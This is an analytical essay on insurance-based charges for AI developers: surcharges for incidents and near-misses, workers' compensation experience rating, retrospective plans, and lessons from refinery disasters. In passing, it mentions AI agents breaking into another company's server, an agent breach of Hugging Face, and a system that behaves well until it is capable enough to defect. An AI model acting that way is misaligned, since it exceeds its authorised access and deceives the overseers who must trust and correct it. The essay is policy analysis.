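# Experience rating for AI developers when a catastrophic loss could never be collected

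## Why an extinction-scale loss cannot be charged, and what could be

Experience rating bases an insured party's premium (the price of cover for a period) on its own past record, not only on the average for its class. An employer whose workers often get hurt pays more than a safer firm in the same trade. Motor insurers usually use a bonus-malus system, a scale on which claim-free years lower the premium and at-fault claims raise it. Experience rating makes the insurer's prices more accurate and gives customers a reason to be careful.

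An insurer typically bases a customer's premium on a weighted average of the average cost for the customer's class and the customer's own losses. The weight given to the customer's own losses is called the credibility weight. If the class average implies a premium of $100 million, the customer's own losses imply $200 million, and the credibility weight is 30%, the customer pays $130 million. Under retrospective rating, the insurer recalculates the premium after the period ends, based on the losses in that period and subject to a minimum and a maximum.

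Insurance for large risks comes in layers. The customer pays the first part of each loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the next part. Sometimes a government also provides a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a stated level. Retentions exist partly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident.

Several writers on AI policy want the companies that develop the most capable AI systems to pay premiums or similar charges. Some of the harm these writers have in mind is far beyond anything insurers have dealt with. An extinction-scale loss would leave no court, insurer or government to collect for it, so nobody could raise the developer's premium afterwards. An insurer or a state could only charge for smaller, earlier events and hope that the care a developer takes to avoid those charges also makes the extinction-scale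 loss less likely.

### Liability as a deterrent

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains the deterrent with a car trip. A driver bears most of the consequences for time, petrol and exercise, and usually weighs them sensibly, but the risk of hitting a pedestrian falls on somebody else. If the law makes the driver pay for the injury, the driver considers that risk too, and slows down, stops texting or skips the trip. Weil wants liability to work the same way for AI developers. He thinks the government would then not need to know which precautions work, because developers, who know more, would have a motive to find out.

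*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard model of this idea. In it, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss from an accident. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. At that level 1 + p′(x)ℓ = 0, where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar of care, so the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, a risk-neutral injurer with enough money to pay ℓ minimises the same sum and so chooses the same care.

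A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could order, and damages deter it only up to the value of its assets. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. A judgment-proof injurer therefore takes too little care, and none at all if its assets are low enough. It also takes up activities it should avoid. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

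The distortion is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who has taken due care owes nothing and so gains a lot by meeting the standard. This helps less with AI because, as Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, negligence law would require only well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

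In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. His example is a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to the uninsured person and, if the insurer sees the extra care and lowers the premium, $500 to the insured one.

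If the insurer cannot observe how much care the injurer takes, full compulsory cover makes matters worse. In Shavell's 1986 model, the injurer then takes no care at all. The utility in his example would buy safety devices, which an inspector can verify, and spend less on training its operators. Experience rating is a way around this problem, because an insurer that cannot judge the training can still count the accidents. But for an extinction-scale loss, there are no relevant accidents to count until it is too late.

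The race for market share and founders' overconfidence may distort the biggest developers' choices more than a lack of assets does. Trout (2025) leans towards this view in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, after testing their finances against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it, but several start-ups probably could not. The result surprised Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the main problem. He doubts that OpenAI's or xAI's chief executive would act much differently if the company had to keep $20 billion in cash, though he admits this is a gut judgment. If he is right, even charges that developers can easily pay may move them less than the model predicts. His threshold also has little bearing on losses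 in the trillions, where every company is judgment-proof.

### Nobody left to send the bill

Compulsory insurance works by having a richer party pay for losses the injurer can't cover. If the loss is large enough, no party is rich enough to do this. Trout puts the surplus behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States at about $1.1 trillion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reports that COVID-19 cost the country an estimated $16 trillion and concludes that insurers are themselves judgment-proof for the most extreme AI risks. Competition will not push insurers to price a loss that would bankrupt them anyway, so the premium will not reflect it.

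The US government's programme for terrorism losses shares the cost of very large attacks with insurers, up to $100 billion a year, and Weil notes that Congress could set a higher cap for AI. A government also has a selfish reason to charge for this kind of promise in advance, since it would probably end up helping the victims anyway. Trout (2024) makes that argument in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* but withdraws it for existential risks in a footnote, because there "governments are also judgment-proof". He calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. It differs in kind from the utility's problem because a law can require the utility to find a guarantor, whereas no guarantor exists for human extinction.

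The developer's own people would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. When Filan raised this point, Weil agreed that destroying the world is bad for whoever does it, but he did not think they would feel a loss as great as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future generations. They bear only a small part of the harm and do not factor the rest into their decisions.

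So the charge has to come early and be based on something else, either an incident or a near-miss. An incident is an event in which an AI system or other hazardous activity caused harm or unauthorized access. A near-miss caused little or no harm but could have caused much more. If an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, that is an incident, but if it tries and finds the server switched off, that is a near-miss. Weil uses "near-miss" more loosely, for lawsuits over real injuries that could easily have been far worse, and would charge for the uncollectable risk through punitive damages in those lawsuits. Trout would have the government charge a fee for each training run, priced according to its risk. Experience rating would charge through the insurance premium, so the relevant amount is the surcharge, which is the total extra payment over all later years that results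 from one recorded event.

### How large the surcharge would have to be

A small extension of Shavell's model gives the answer. Suppose that a developer spends x a year on care. Incidents then occur at a rate of λ(x) per year, and a catastrophe has a yearly probability of p(x). A catastrophe costs H. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)H,

which means 1 = −p′(x)H. The developer will never pay H. If it pays a surcharge s for each incident instead, it minimises

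x + sλ(x),

and stops adding care where 1 = −sλ′(x). The two stopping points coincide if sλ′ = Hp′, or

s = H · p′/λ′.

Both slopes are negative if care works, so the surcharge s is positive. Ordinary compensation for the victims of an incident would add the same term to both sums and cancel out, so s is charged in addition to that compensation. If the developer already counts part of the catastrophe as its own loss, that part is subtracted from H.

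The ratio in the formula compares how much extra care reduces each kind of event, not how common each kind is. Suppose another $100 million spent on care would prevent one incident every two years and lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in ten thousand. With H at $10 trillion, that reduction in risk is worth $1 billion a year. Since the extra care prevents half an incident a year, the surcharge must be $2 billion per incident for the developer to save that $1 billion, whether it has five incidents a year or fifty.

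A correlation between incidents and catastrophic risk is therefore not enough. Developers that run more agents may well have more incidents and also pose more danger, so an insurer comparing companies would find that the two go together. But suppose a developer can prevent most of its incidents with a cheap filter that blocks the particular commands that caused them. Incidents fall but p does not change, so p′ is zero and no surcharge helps. A larger surcharge only leads the developer to add more filters. If the filter also hides a fault that engineers would otherwise have found and repaired, p could rise, and the surcharge would do harm.

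Developers can choose among many kinds of care, and a surcharge rewards whichever kind prevents a charged event at the lowest cost. Weil acknowledges in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that liability could lead companies to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. He proposes giving heavy weight to the link between the particular harm and the larger risk. In the terms used here, someone has to estimate p′/λ′ separately for each type of incident and charge nothing extra for those where it is close to zero.

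The main dispute is over how often the ratio is close to zero, which neither Weil nor Trout measures. Weil argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as security against model theft, containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents, mostly reduce the worst risks too. He cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Trout suspected in 2024 that correlates of uninsurable risk might be hard to find, and that courts would estimate them badly. Weil's list is plausible for accidents caused by weak containment. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise, since such a system might generate no incidents for the insurer to count.

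### An illustrative calculation

This illustration takes the harm H to be $10 trillion, the yearly probability p of a catastrophe to be 0.1% and the incident rate λ to be five a year. It assumes that p is proportional to λ, so care that halves the number of incidents also halves the chance of a catastrophe. The expected harm is then $10 billion a year, which gives a surcharge of $2 billion for each of the five incidents.

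The answer is sensitive to every assumption, as a few variations show.

| Change to the example | Surcharge per incident |
|---|---|
| None | $2 billion |
| Care that halves incidents lowers catastrophic risk by only about 5% | about $200 million |
| One incident in twenty years, instead of five a year | $200 billion |
| H of $80 quadrillion | $16 trillion |
| Care against incidents leaves catastrophic risk unchanged | none that helps |

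The charge in the second row is smaller, and so easier to collect, only because the care it pays for does less good. The third row shows what happens if small failures rarely precede large ones. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if warning shots are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. The $80 quadrillion in the fourth row is eight billion lives at about $10 million each, roughly the value Filan gives for a life in US regulation. Applying an American figure to the whole world is crude, and the total leaves out future generations. Even so, it shows that $10 trillion is a very low price for extinction, less than the estimated cost of COVID-19 to one country. A surcharge based on anything like the full price would itself be uncollectable, unless care reduced catastrophic risk very little for each incident it prevented.

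Ordinary experience rating collects far less than the $2 billion target. If a developer pays a premium of $200 million a year and one incident raises it by 50% for three years, the insurer collects an extra $300 million, or 15% of the target. Even the $200 million premium is a generous guess. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, thought that a leading developer might plausibly pay about $10 million a year for catastrophe cover, and that five such companies might together support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At a $10 million premium, the same 50% increase would bring in $15 million over three years, less than 1% of the target.

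Raising the surcharge to the full $2 billion brings back the judgment-proof problem, though for a smaller sum. A single charge of that size would have been about twenty times the annualised revenue that Trout reports for the start-up Cohere in 2025. The richest developers could pay it, but the others could not, so it would deter them no better than damages beyond their means.

### Four questions for any scheme

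The ratio p′/λ′ measures how well the charged events track the catastrophe. A scheme needs some evidence that the care that makes small events rarer also makes the catastrophe less likely. A high count of small events at dangerous firms does not establish this.

The developer is charged only for incidents the insurer hears about, so if half go unreported, it faces half the surcharge. It can therefore lower its bill by reporting less, and a larger charge gives it more reason to do so. Near-misses are especially easy to leave unreported, because often nobody outside the company knows they happened.

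Whether the charge is large enough depends on how one event's total cost to the payer, over all later years, compares with the harm that the same care would have averted. In the example, the two differed by a factor of nearly seven, with H set very low.

Most surcharges are paid in instalments, so their expected cost to a developer depends on whether it expects to be around to pay them. If a developer sees only an even chance each year of still being in business and paying premiums, three yearly payments of $100 million have an expected cost of $87.5 million, before interest. A company whose leaders believe that the race for advanced AI will be over in a few years may put the cost even lower.

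## Workers' compensation: premiums that follow an employer's injuries

Workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages, whether or not the employer was at fault. In the United States, an employer's premium starts from the average rate for its trade, set in dollars per $100 of payroll. Experience rating is compulsory for employers whose premium is above a threshold set by the state. A rating organisation calculates the employer's experience modification, or "mod", and the insurer multiplies the premium by it. A mod of 1.25 raises a $100,000 premium to $125,000.

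In most states, the rating organisation is the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI). According to NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide for employers, 39 jurisdictions had approved its plan by 2021. An employer keeps its mod when it changes insurers, so it can't shed a bad record by switching. Reorganising doesn't help much either, because NCCI combines the records of businesses with more than 50% common ownership and generally transfers a firm's record to its buyer. A scheme for AI developers would need similar rules, or a developer could run its riskiest tests through a new subsidiary with no record.

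### The formula

The mod compares an employer's losses over roughly three years with the losses of an average employer that has the same payroll in the same trades:

Mod = (Ap + W·Ae + (1 − W)·Ee + B) / (E + B)

NCCI divides every claim at a fixed amount called the split point. The part below it is primary loss and the part above it is excess loss. With a split point of $18,500, a $50,000 claim has $18,500 of primary loss and $31,500 of excess loss. Ap and Ae are the employer's actual primary and excess losses. E is the expected loss for the average employer, and Ee is the excess part of E. W, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the employer's actual excess losses, and Ee gets the remaining weight, 1 − W. The ballast B is added to both the numerator and the denominator to keep the mod close to 1.

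Suppose E is $100,000, of which $60,000 is excess, W is 0.2, and B is $20,000. The bottom of the fraction is $120,000. If ten workers each have a $10,000 claim, all of the loss is primary, and the top is $100,000 + $0 + $48,000 + $20,000 = $168,000. The mod is 1.40. If one worker has a $100,000 claim instead, $18,500 is primary and $81,500 is excess, of which the formula counts a fifth, or $16,300. The top is now $18,500 + $16,300 + $48,000 + $20,000 = $102,800, and the mod is 0.86.

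The insurer pays $100,000 in both cases, but the employer with ten small claims pays 40% more than the average for its class, while the employer with one large claim pays 14% less. The large claim still raises the second employer's premium, since its mod would have been 0.57 with no claims, but only by about a third as much as the ten small claims would. The sample worksheet in NCCI's guide shows the same effect. The employer's counted losses are $100,569, against an expected $176,190, yet its mod is 1.00 because its primary losses are higher than expected.

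The formula has stayed the same in recent years, but the numbers in it have changed. NCCI used to set a single split point for all the states in its plan, but now sets one for each state. *NCCI Changes to 2024 Experience Mod Rating Data*, by the insurance brokers Karas and Bizer (2024), lists 2024 values from $13,300 in Utah to $38,000 in Louisiana. Texas approved the change in an order that replaced the countrywide split point of $18,500 with $16,500 (Texas Department of Insurance, *National Council on Compensation Insurance Filing Item E-1409*, 2023). The department's *Advisory Loss Costs* gives a split point of $16,000 from July 2026.

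The table applies the current Texas values to the same employer, again assuming that 60% of expected losses are excess, which is close to the average share NCCI aims for in each state.

| | Example above | Texas, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Split point | $18,500 | $16,000 |
| Weight W | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ballast B | $20,000 | $32,430 |
| Cap on a single claim | none | $113,500 |
| Mod with no claims | 0.57 | 0.63 |
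| Mod with ten $10,000 claims | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Mod with one $100,000 claim | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Mod with one $10 million claim | 17.36 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the cap means that a small employer whose only claim cost $10 million still pays less than the average for its class. Without the cap, that one injury would multiply the employer's premium by 17.

### Why rating plans discount the largest losses

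Actuaries design the mod to predict an employer's future losses, and they give a record only as much weight as its predictive value justifies. Fisher, McTaggart and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Risk Rating*, a study note for trainee actuaries, give the basic formula for the credibility weight:

Z = E / (E + K)

The numerator of K measures how much an employer's losses vary from year to year through luck alone, and the denominator measures how much employers in the same class really differ from each other. If luck dominates, K is large and the employer's record gets little weight. If E is $300,000 and K is $100,000, the record gets a weight of 75%.

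The NCCI formula has two such weights, E/(E + B) for primary losses and W times that for excess losses. For the small Texas employer in the table, they are 76% and 12%. For a Texas employer with expected losses of $10 million, they are higher, about 95% and 78%, because chance has less effect on total losses when there are many claims.

NCCI defends the low weight on excess losses by comparing two employers of the same size in the same trade. One has a single $50,000 loss and the other has ten losses that add up to $50,000. NCCI expects the second to cost more in future, since any of its ten accidents could have been far more expensive in slightly different circumstances. An accident's cost also often has little to do with safety. The death of a worker in their twenties with a spouse and three children costs the insurer much more than the death of a worker in their fifties with no dependants.

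Very large claims get even less weight. NCCI now sets the cap at the 95th percentile of claims for injuries that keep people off work. SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, a summary from Oregon's state-chartered insurer, says this is because large outliers are not expected to predict future losses. Fisher and colleagues add that many plans also limit the mod itself, and the North Carolina Rate Bureau (NCRB) has such a limit.

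All this makes sense for an insurer, but the surcharge for a disaster is tiny compared with the loss. Suppose an employer has steady expected losses and, leaving out the insurer's expenses, pays a third of E each year at a mod of 1. A claim above the Texas cap then adds about $24,000 to the small employer's premiums over three years, and about $91,000 to the $10 million employer's. If the claim is for a lifelong disability that costs the insurer $5 million, those sums are 0.5% and 1.8% of the loss. Texas has a separate cap of $227,000 for accidents that injure several people, so an explosion that killed fifteen workers would enter the formula at no more than that.

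For an extinction-scale loss, the credibility problem is worse, because an insurer learns almost nothing from a clean record. Suppose half the AI developers in a class have a 0.05% yearly chance of catastrophe and the other half have a 0.15% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart would estimate 0.1% for each. After a developer goes ten years without a catastrophe, the insurer should lower that estimate only to 0.09975%. The riskier developers would therefore pay practically the same premium as the safer ones, despite being three times as likely to have a catastrophe. An insurer has to use smaller events to tell them apart, as NCCI does with injuries.

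NCCI's argument for counting small events assumes that cheap and expensive accidents have the same causes. That is reasonable for falls from ladders, where a foot or two may separate a bruise from a broken neck. It is less reasonable in a refinery, where the hazards that cause explosions are mostly different from those that cause sprained backs, as the 2005 Texas City disaster suggests. NCCI needs small claims only to predict an employer's total costs, most of which come from ordinary injuries, and it could do that well while knowing very little about which employer will have an explosion.

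Predicting losses also conflicts with deterring them. Fisher and colleagues warn against treating the mod as a way to "charge back" past losses. They consider it fair to charge for a loss only to the extent that it reveals something about the future. The $2 billion surcharge per incident in the first section's example was based on the harm that extra care would avert, not on what the insurer expected to pay out. An insurer that charged it would lose the customer to a rival offering a fair price.

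*Rate-Making Process in Property and Casualty Insurance*, an older law article, argues that the rewards and penalties an insurer can fairly offer are generally too small to change a customer's attitude to risk. Workers' compensation insurers had tried to put safety first with schedule rating, which adjusts the premium for conditions at the workplace. The article concludes that this could work as an incentive, but it sacrificed so much fairness that insurers mostly had to give it up. If the article is right, a surcharge big enough to deter catastrophes would have to come from a government, as a fee or a tax, or from a compulsory plan that no insurer could undercut.

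### Retrospective rating and its maximum

The mod uses past claims to set a future premium. A retrospective plan goes back and changes the premium for the period in which the claims occurred. The formula, as set out by the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in this field, is

R = (b + C·L)·T, subject to H ≤ R ≤ G.

R is the recalculated premium, b is a basic charge, and L is the employer's actual losses, which the plan may limit per accident. C adds the expenses that rise with losses, and T adds taxes. H is the minimum premium and G is the maximum. The New York Compensation Insurance Rating Board (NYCIRB) uses the same formula, with a minimum and a maximum selected for each plan.

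Suppose that b is $250,000, C is 1.1, T is 1.03, the minimum is $500,000 and the maximum is $1.5 million. An employer with losses of $400,000 pays ($250,000 + $440,000) × 1.03, or about $711,000. Every further dollar of loss costs it $1.13. This is a much stronger incentive than the mod provides, and it takes effect sooner. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) counts that responsiveness as an advantage when the main aim is to get employers to take part in risk-control programmes. The drawback is that the employer's costs fluctuate from year to year.

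The incentive stops once the premium reaches its maximum. In this example, the maximum is $1.5 million, which the employer reaches at about $1.1 million of losses. If the employer already has $400,000 of losses and then has an accident that costs $50 million, it pays about $789,000 more in premium, or 1.6% of the accident's cost. If its losses pass the $1.1 million level by June, new injuries in the second half of the year add nothing to that year's premium. Cutting losses below about $214,000 doesn't lower the premium either.

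The maximum works like the limited assets of Shavell's judgment-proof injurer. An employer with a $1.5 million maximum treats a $50 million accident like one that just reaches the maximum. Unlike Shavell's injurer, the employer chose its limit, because protection against very large losses is the main reason to buy insurance. A regulator could forbid maximums for AI developers, but a developer's assets would still limit what it could pay.

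A retrospective plan could still be useful for incidents of moderate size. A developer that expects the race for advanced AI to be over in a few years would care more about a bill this year than about a higher premium three years from now. But the plan would charge only for losses, so a near-miss that cost nobody any money would not raise the bill unless someone first assigned it a notional loss.

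### Evidence on injuries

Researchers find it hard to tell whether these premiums make workplaces safer, because nearly every large employer is already in such a scheme, leaving few firms outside one to compare them with. They have mostly compared states with each other, or large firms with small ones.

The study most relevant to fatal accidents is Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), which combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work to examine how fatality rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. Higher benefits could make workers less careful, but they also raise employers' premiums and so give employers a reason to invest in safety. The results suggested that employers' investment in safety at least offset any loss of care by workers. Moore and Viscusi estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher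 without workers' compensation.

Deaths are good data here because an employer can hardly hide one. But the estimate is for workers' compensation as a whole, not for experience rating, and it extrapolates from the benefit levels of one period to no benefits at all. It also concerns deaths in ordinary occupational accidents. If a death adds as little to a premium as it does under today's caps, much of any effect on deaths presumably comes from employers trying to avoid injuries in general, or from large employers who bear most of their own losses.

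Comparing large employers with small ones would better isolate the effect of experience rating. When a state raises its benefits, workers at firms of all sizes have more reason to file a claim, but only employers with experience-rated premiums pay for their own extra claims. A large employer's premium depends more on its own record than a small employer's does. If experience rating makes employers take more care, higher benefits should therefore raise recorded injuries less in large firms than in small ones. But large firms also have staff who manage claims and dispute doubtful ones, which could produce the same pattern without any improvement in safety.

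Governments can also fine employers directly. A fine is a single penalty for a specific breach, and governments can impose it whether or not the breach has hurt anyone yet. Both features would suit a charge for AI near-misses.

Moore and Viscusi's estimate suggests that workers' compensation makes work safer on balance, but it does not show how much experience rating contributes. It also does not measure p′/λ′, the ratio of averted catastrophe risk to averted incidents from the first section. A study of that ratio would have to track rare disasters at firms with stronger and weaker incentives, and there may be too few disasters for such a comparison.

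### Claims that employers keep off the record

An employer can lower its mod by preventing injuries or by preventing claims. It can pay the doctor's bill itself, bring an injured worker back to a desk job so that no lost time is recorded, or make clear that workers who file claims are unwelcome. Some of these practices are illegal, though others, such as a sensible return to light duties, are good for the worker.

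An employer can often save money by paying for an injury itself and not reporting it. In the worked example, a $10,000 claim adds $10,000/$120,000, or 0.083, to the mod. If the premium is one and a half times expected losses, the employer pays about $12,500 extra over three years, so it would save $2,500 by paying the $10,000 itself. Drivers with small claims on their motor insurance face the same choice.

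NCCI's remedy is to charge less. In most states, the formula counts only 30% of a medical-only claim, one where the injury needed treatment but did not lead to payments for lost wages. NCCI says in its guide that the discount reduces the incentive to pay such claims without reporting them. In the example, it lowers the surcharge from $12,500 to $3,750, and the employer now does better by reporting the injury. The employer also has less reason to prevent the injury, but NCCI evidently accepts this for minor injuries in exchange for better reporting.

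An employer may worry more about losing contracts than about its premium. When Texas consulted on NCCI's 2022 changes, the insurer Texas Mutual wrote that some small employers paid claims themselves to keep their mod from going above 1, because large clients often refuse to contract with firms above that level. It feared that the changes would raise the mod for more than 70% of its experience-rated customers and push more of them into hiding claims. NCCI replied that most mods would move by less than 5% and that only about 0.1% of Texas mods would cross from below 1 to above it. The Texas Department of Insurance approved the changes. A discount in the formula does little for a firm that could lose its biggest customer over its mod. AI developers sell to governments and large companies, which might well refuse to contract with a developer that has a bad insurance record.

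It is uncertain how many claims are never filed, because nobody records them. Employers are responsible for some of this underreporting, but some workers also think their injury is too slight to claim for or don't know that they can claim. These gaps make claims records a poor basis for comparing firms, especially if the firms with the most injuries report the smallest share of them.

Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board, which runs the province's workers' compensation scheme, paid rebates to employers whose claims cost less than expected and charged extra to those whose claims cost more. An employer could receive a rebate even though one of its workers had died in an accident. A death without dependants can be a cheap claim, so a large employer with few other claims could still have lower total costs than expected. The board later adopted a policy under which an employer could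 lose that year's rebate after a traumatic death.

This dealt with the most embarrassing cases but did little about hidden injuries. In 2015, the province made it an offence to discourage workers from filing claims and raised the maximum fine for companies to $500,000. In 2020, the board replaced the rebates with premiums set in advance from several years of claims and limited how much an employer's rate could change in one year.

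The 2020 system gives an employer less to gain from hiding any one claim but, for the same reason, less to gain from preventing one. This trade-off would be harsher for a regulator of AI developers. An injured worker knows about the injury and has a legal right to claim, so an employer who wants to hide it has to deter someone who wants to be paid. After a near-miss at an AI developer, there is often no such person, which makes the near-miss easier to hide.

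### Claims that arrive late

Even a promptly reported injury does not affect the premium right away. The mod uses policies that began between 21 and 57 months earlier, partly because insurers need time to value the claims. If an employer's policies start each January, an injury in January 2020 first affects the premium in January 2022 and drops out after 2024. The developer in the first section has an even chance each year of staying in business, so delaying its payments by one year would halve their expected cost, from $87.5 million to $43.75 million.

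Occupational diseases take far longer to appear. Mesothelioma, the cancer caused by asbestos, usually develops decades after exposure. The claim normally goes to the policy in force when the worker was last exposed, and that policy has long since left the three-year window, so the claim never changes the employer's mod. A manager who saved money on dust control in 1970 had probably retired before the first worker fell ill, and the company may have closed.

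A retrospective plan can in principle charge for late claims, because the insurer keeps recalculating the premium as they come in. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that the final cost of such a plan may not be known for many years. A late charge helps only if the employer still exists and can pay it, and it does little for deterrence if the people whose decisions led to the claims have left.

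Some harms from AI could also appear late. If thieves copy a developer's model and someone uses it to cause damage five years later, the year of the theft will have dropped out of a window like NCCI's. It would be better to charge for the theft as soon as it is discovered, before anyone knows how much harm it will do.

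## Refineries and aviation: what near-misses predict and whether they are reported

NCCI counts small injury claims because it expects cheap and expensive accidents to have the same causes. Safety engineers have relied on a similar idea since the 1930s, mostly to decide what to prevent. Refineries and airlines are good places to test this idea, because their worst accidents are rare, kill many people at once and lead to long investigations.

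### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near-misses. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The triangle's usefulness depends on the common-cause hypothesis that near-misses and serious accidents come from the same underlying failures, so a firm that reduces the first will also reduce the second.

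The ratio of near-misses to major injuries doesn't by itself show that reducing near-misses makes major injuries less likely. Suppose a plant has 300 near-misses a year, of which 290 are trips on stairs and 10 are gas leaks, and all its major injuries come from gas leaks. If new handrails prevented every trip, near-misses would fall by about 97%, but the chance of a major injury would stay the same.

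Some of the best evidence for the triangle comes from mines. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes a study which found that less severe events at a mine help predict a later death there. Mining suits this kind of test because federal records cover so many sites. One dataset includes 24,910 establishments over twelve years.

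An insurer could use this result to find the dangerous mines, though perhaps not the ones where an explosion might kill a whole shift. The correlation also doesn't show that preventing minor events saves lives, since a badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind.

The evidence from construction is less favourable. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* cites strong evidence that the ratio of minor to severe injuries is not fixed, and reports key differences between their immediate causes. This is compatible with the mining result, because a careless building site may have both more cut hands and more fatal falls than its neighbour, even though preventing the cuts would not prevent the falls. The mining result may be enough for ranking sites by risk, but a surcharge meant to prevent deaths also depends on the common-cause hypothesis, that minor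 and severe injuries have the same causes.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit. A distillation tower flooded, the pressure rose too high, and hydrocarbons erupted from a vent stack, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. Many of them were in or around work trailers near the stack.

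At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP funded an independent inquiry under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety (hazards such as slips and falls) from process safety (fires, explosions and toxic releases). In the passage that Izundu quotes, the panel found that BP had made significant progress on personal safety but had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

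People at BP had better information than the injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site and a 2003 audit that judged its infrastructure and equipment to be in poor condition. The key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". Two other accidents had killed workers there in 2004. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* recounts that a consultant to the Baker Panel also found that BP had failed to learn from near-misses at all five of its US refineries.

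The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. A Chemical Safety Board investigator said this had reduced attention to rare catastrophes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades.

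An insurer that based BP's premium on injury rates would have made this mistake too, and would have rewarded BP with a lower premium for repeating it. The refinery's blowdown drums vented through open stacks, and attempts to remove them went back to 1991. Replacing them would have cost money and done almost nothing for the injury rate in a normal year, so a manager who wanted a lower premium would have done better to spend the money on gloves and handrails.

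### Counting leaks instead of injuries

Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed eleven people. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Transocean later called 2010 its best year for safety by its own measures, and its executives' bonuses for the year included a reward for safety. After public criticism, several executives gave that money away.

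By then the industry was already changing what it counted. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new safety indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and standards body, published a standard with four tiers of process-safety events.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
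|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | A leak that causes a large fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that causes slight damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower that fills beyond its safe limit |
| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance and management | An overdue inspection of a relief valve |

These indicators have a much stronger causal link to major accidents than sprained backs do. Overfilling a tower is a step toward the kind of accident that happened at Texas City, even if nothing is released, and the repair that prevents the overfill also helps prevent the explosion. It is less clear whether the counts predict major accidents well in practice. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board sees significant advances since 2005, including safer placement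 of trailers and a standard for worker fatigue. Those advances are evidence of better practice, but an insurer can't use them to work out how much an extra Tier 3 event should add to a premium.

Part of the difficulty is that Tier 1 events are rare. Suppose an ordinary refinery averages one every two years and a dangerous refinery averages one a year. Over three years, if events occur independently, the dangerous refinery has a 20% chance of recording at most one event, and the ordinary refinery has a 44% chance of recording two or more, so an insurer would often confuse them. If the ordinary refinery averaged 40 Tier 3 events a year and the dangerous one averaged 80, the insurer could usually use those counts to tell them apart within a year.

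But the lower tiers are also easier to manipulate. Each site largely decides what to count in Tiers 3 and 4, which under the standard are mainly for internal use. A refinery could halve its Tier 3 count by setting slightly wider limits, but it would have trouble reclassifying or hiding a large fire. Insurers would therefore find it hardest to compare companies on the indicators that occur often enough to be useful.

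### When a near-miss looks like a success

Even accurate counts don't help if managers take comfort from them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people count a near-miss as a success because it ended well, and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, every participant received data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley proposed that people with near-miss information would perceive less risk and therefore choose riskier options, even though the earlier escapes were partly luck.

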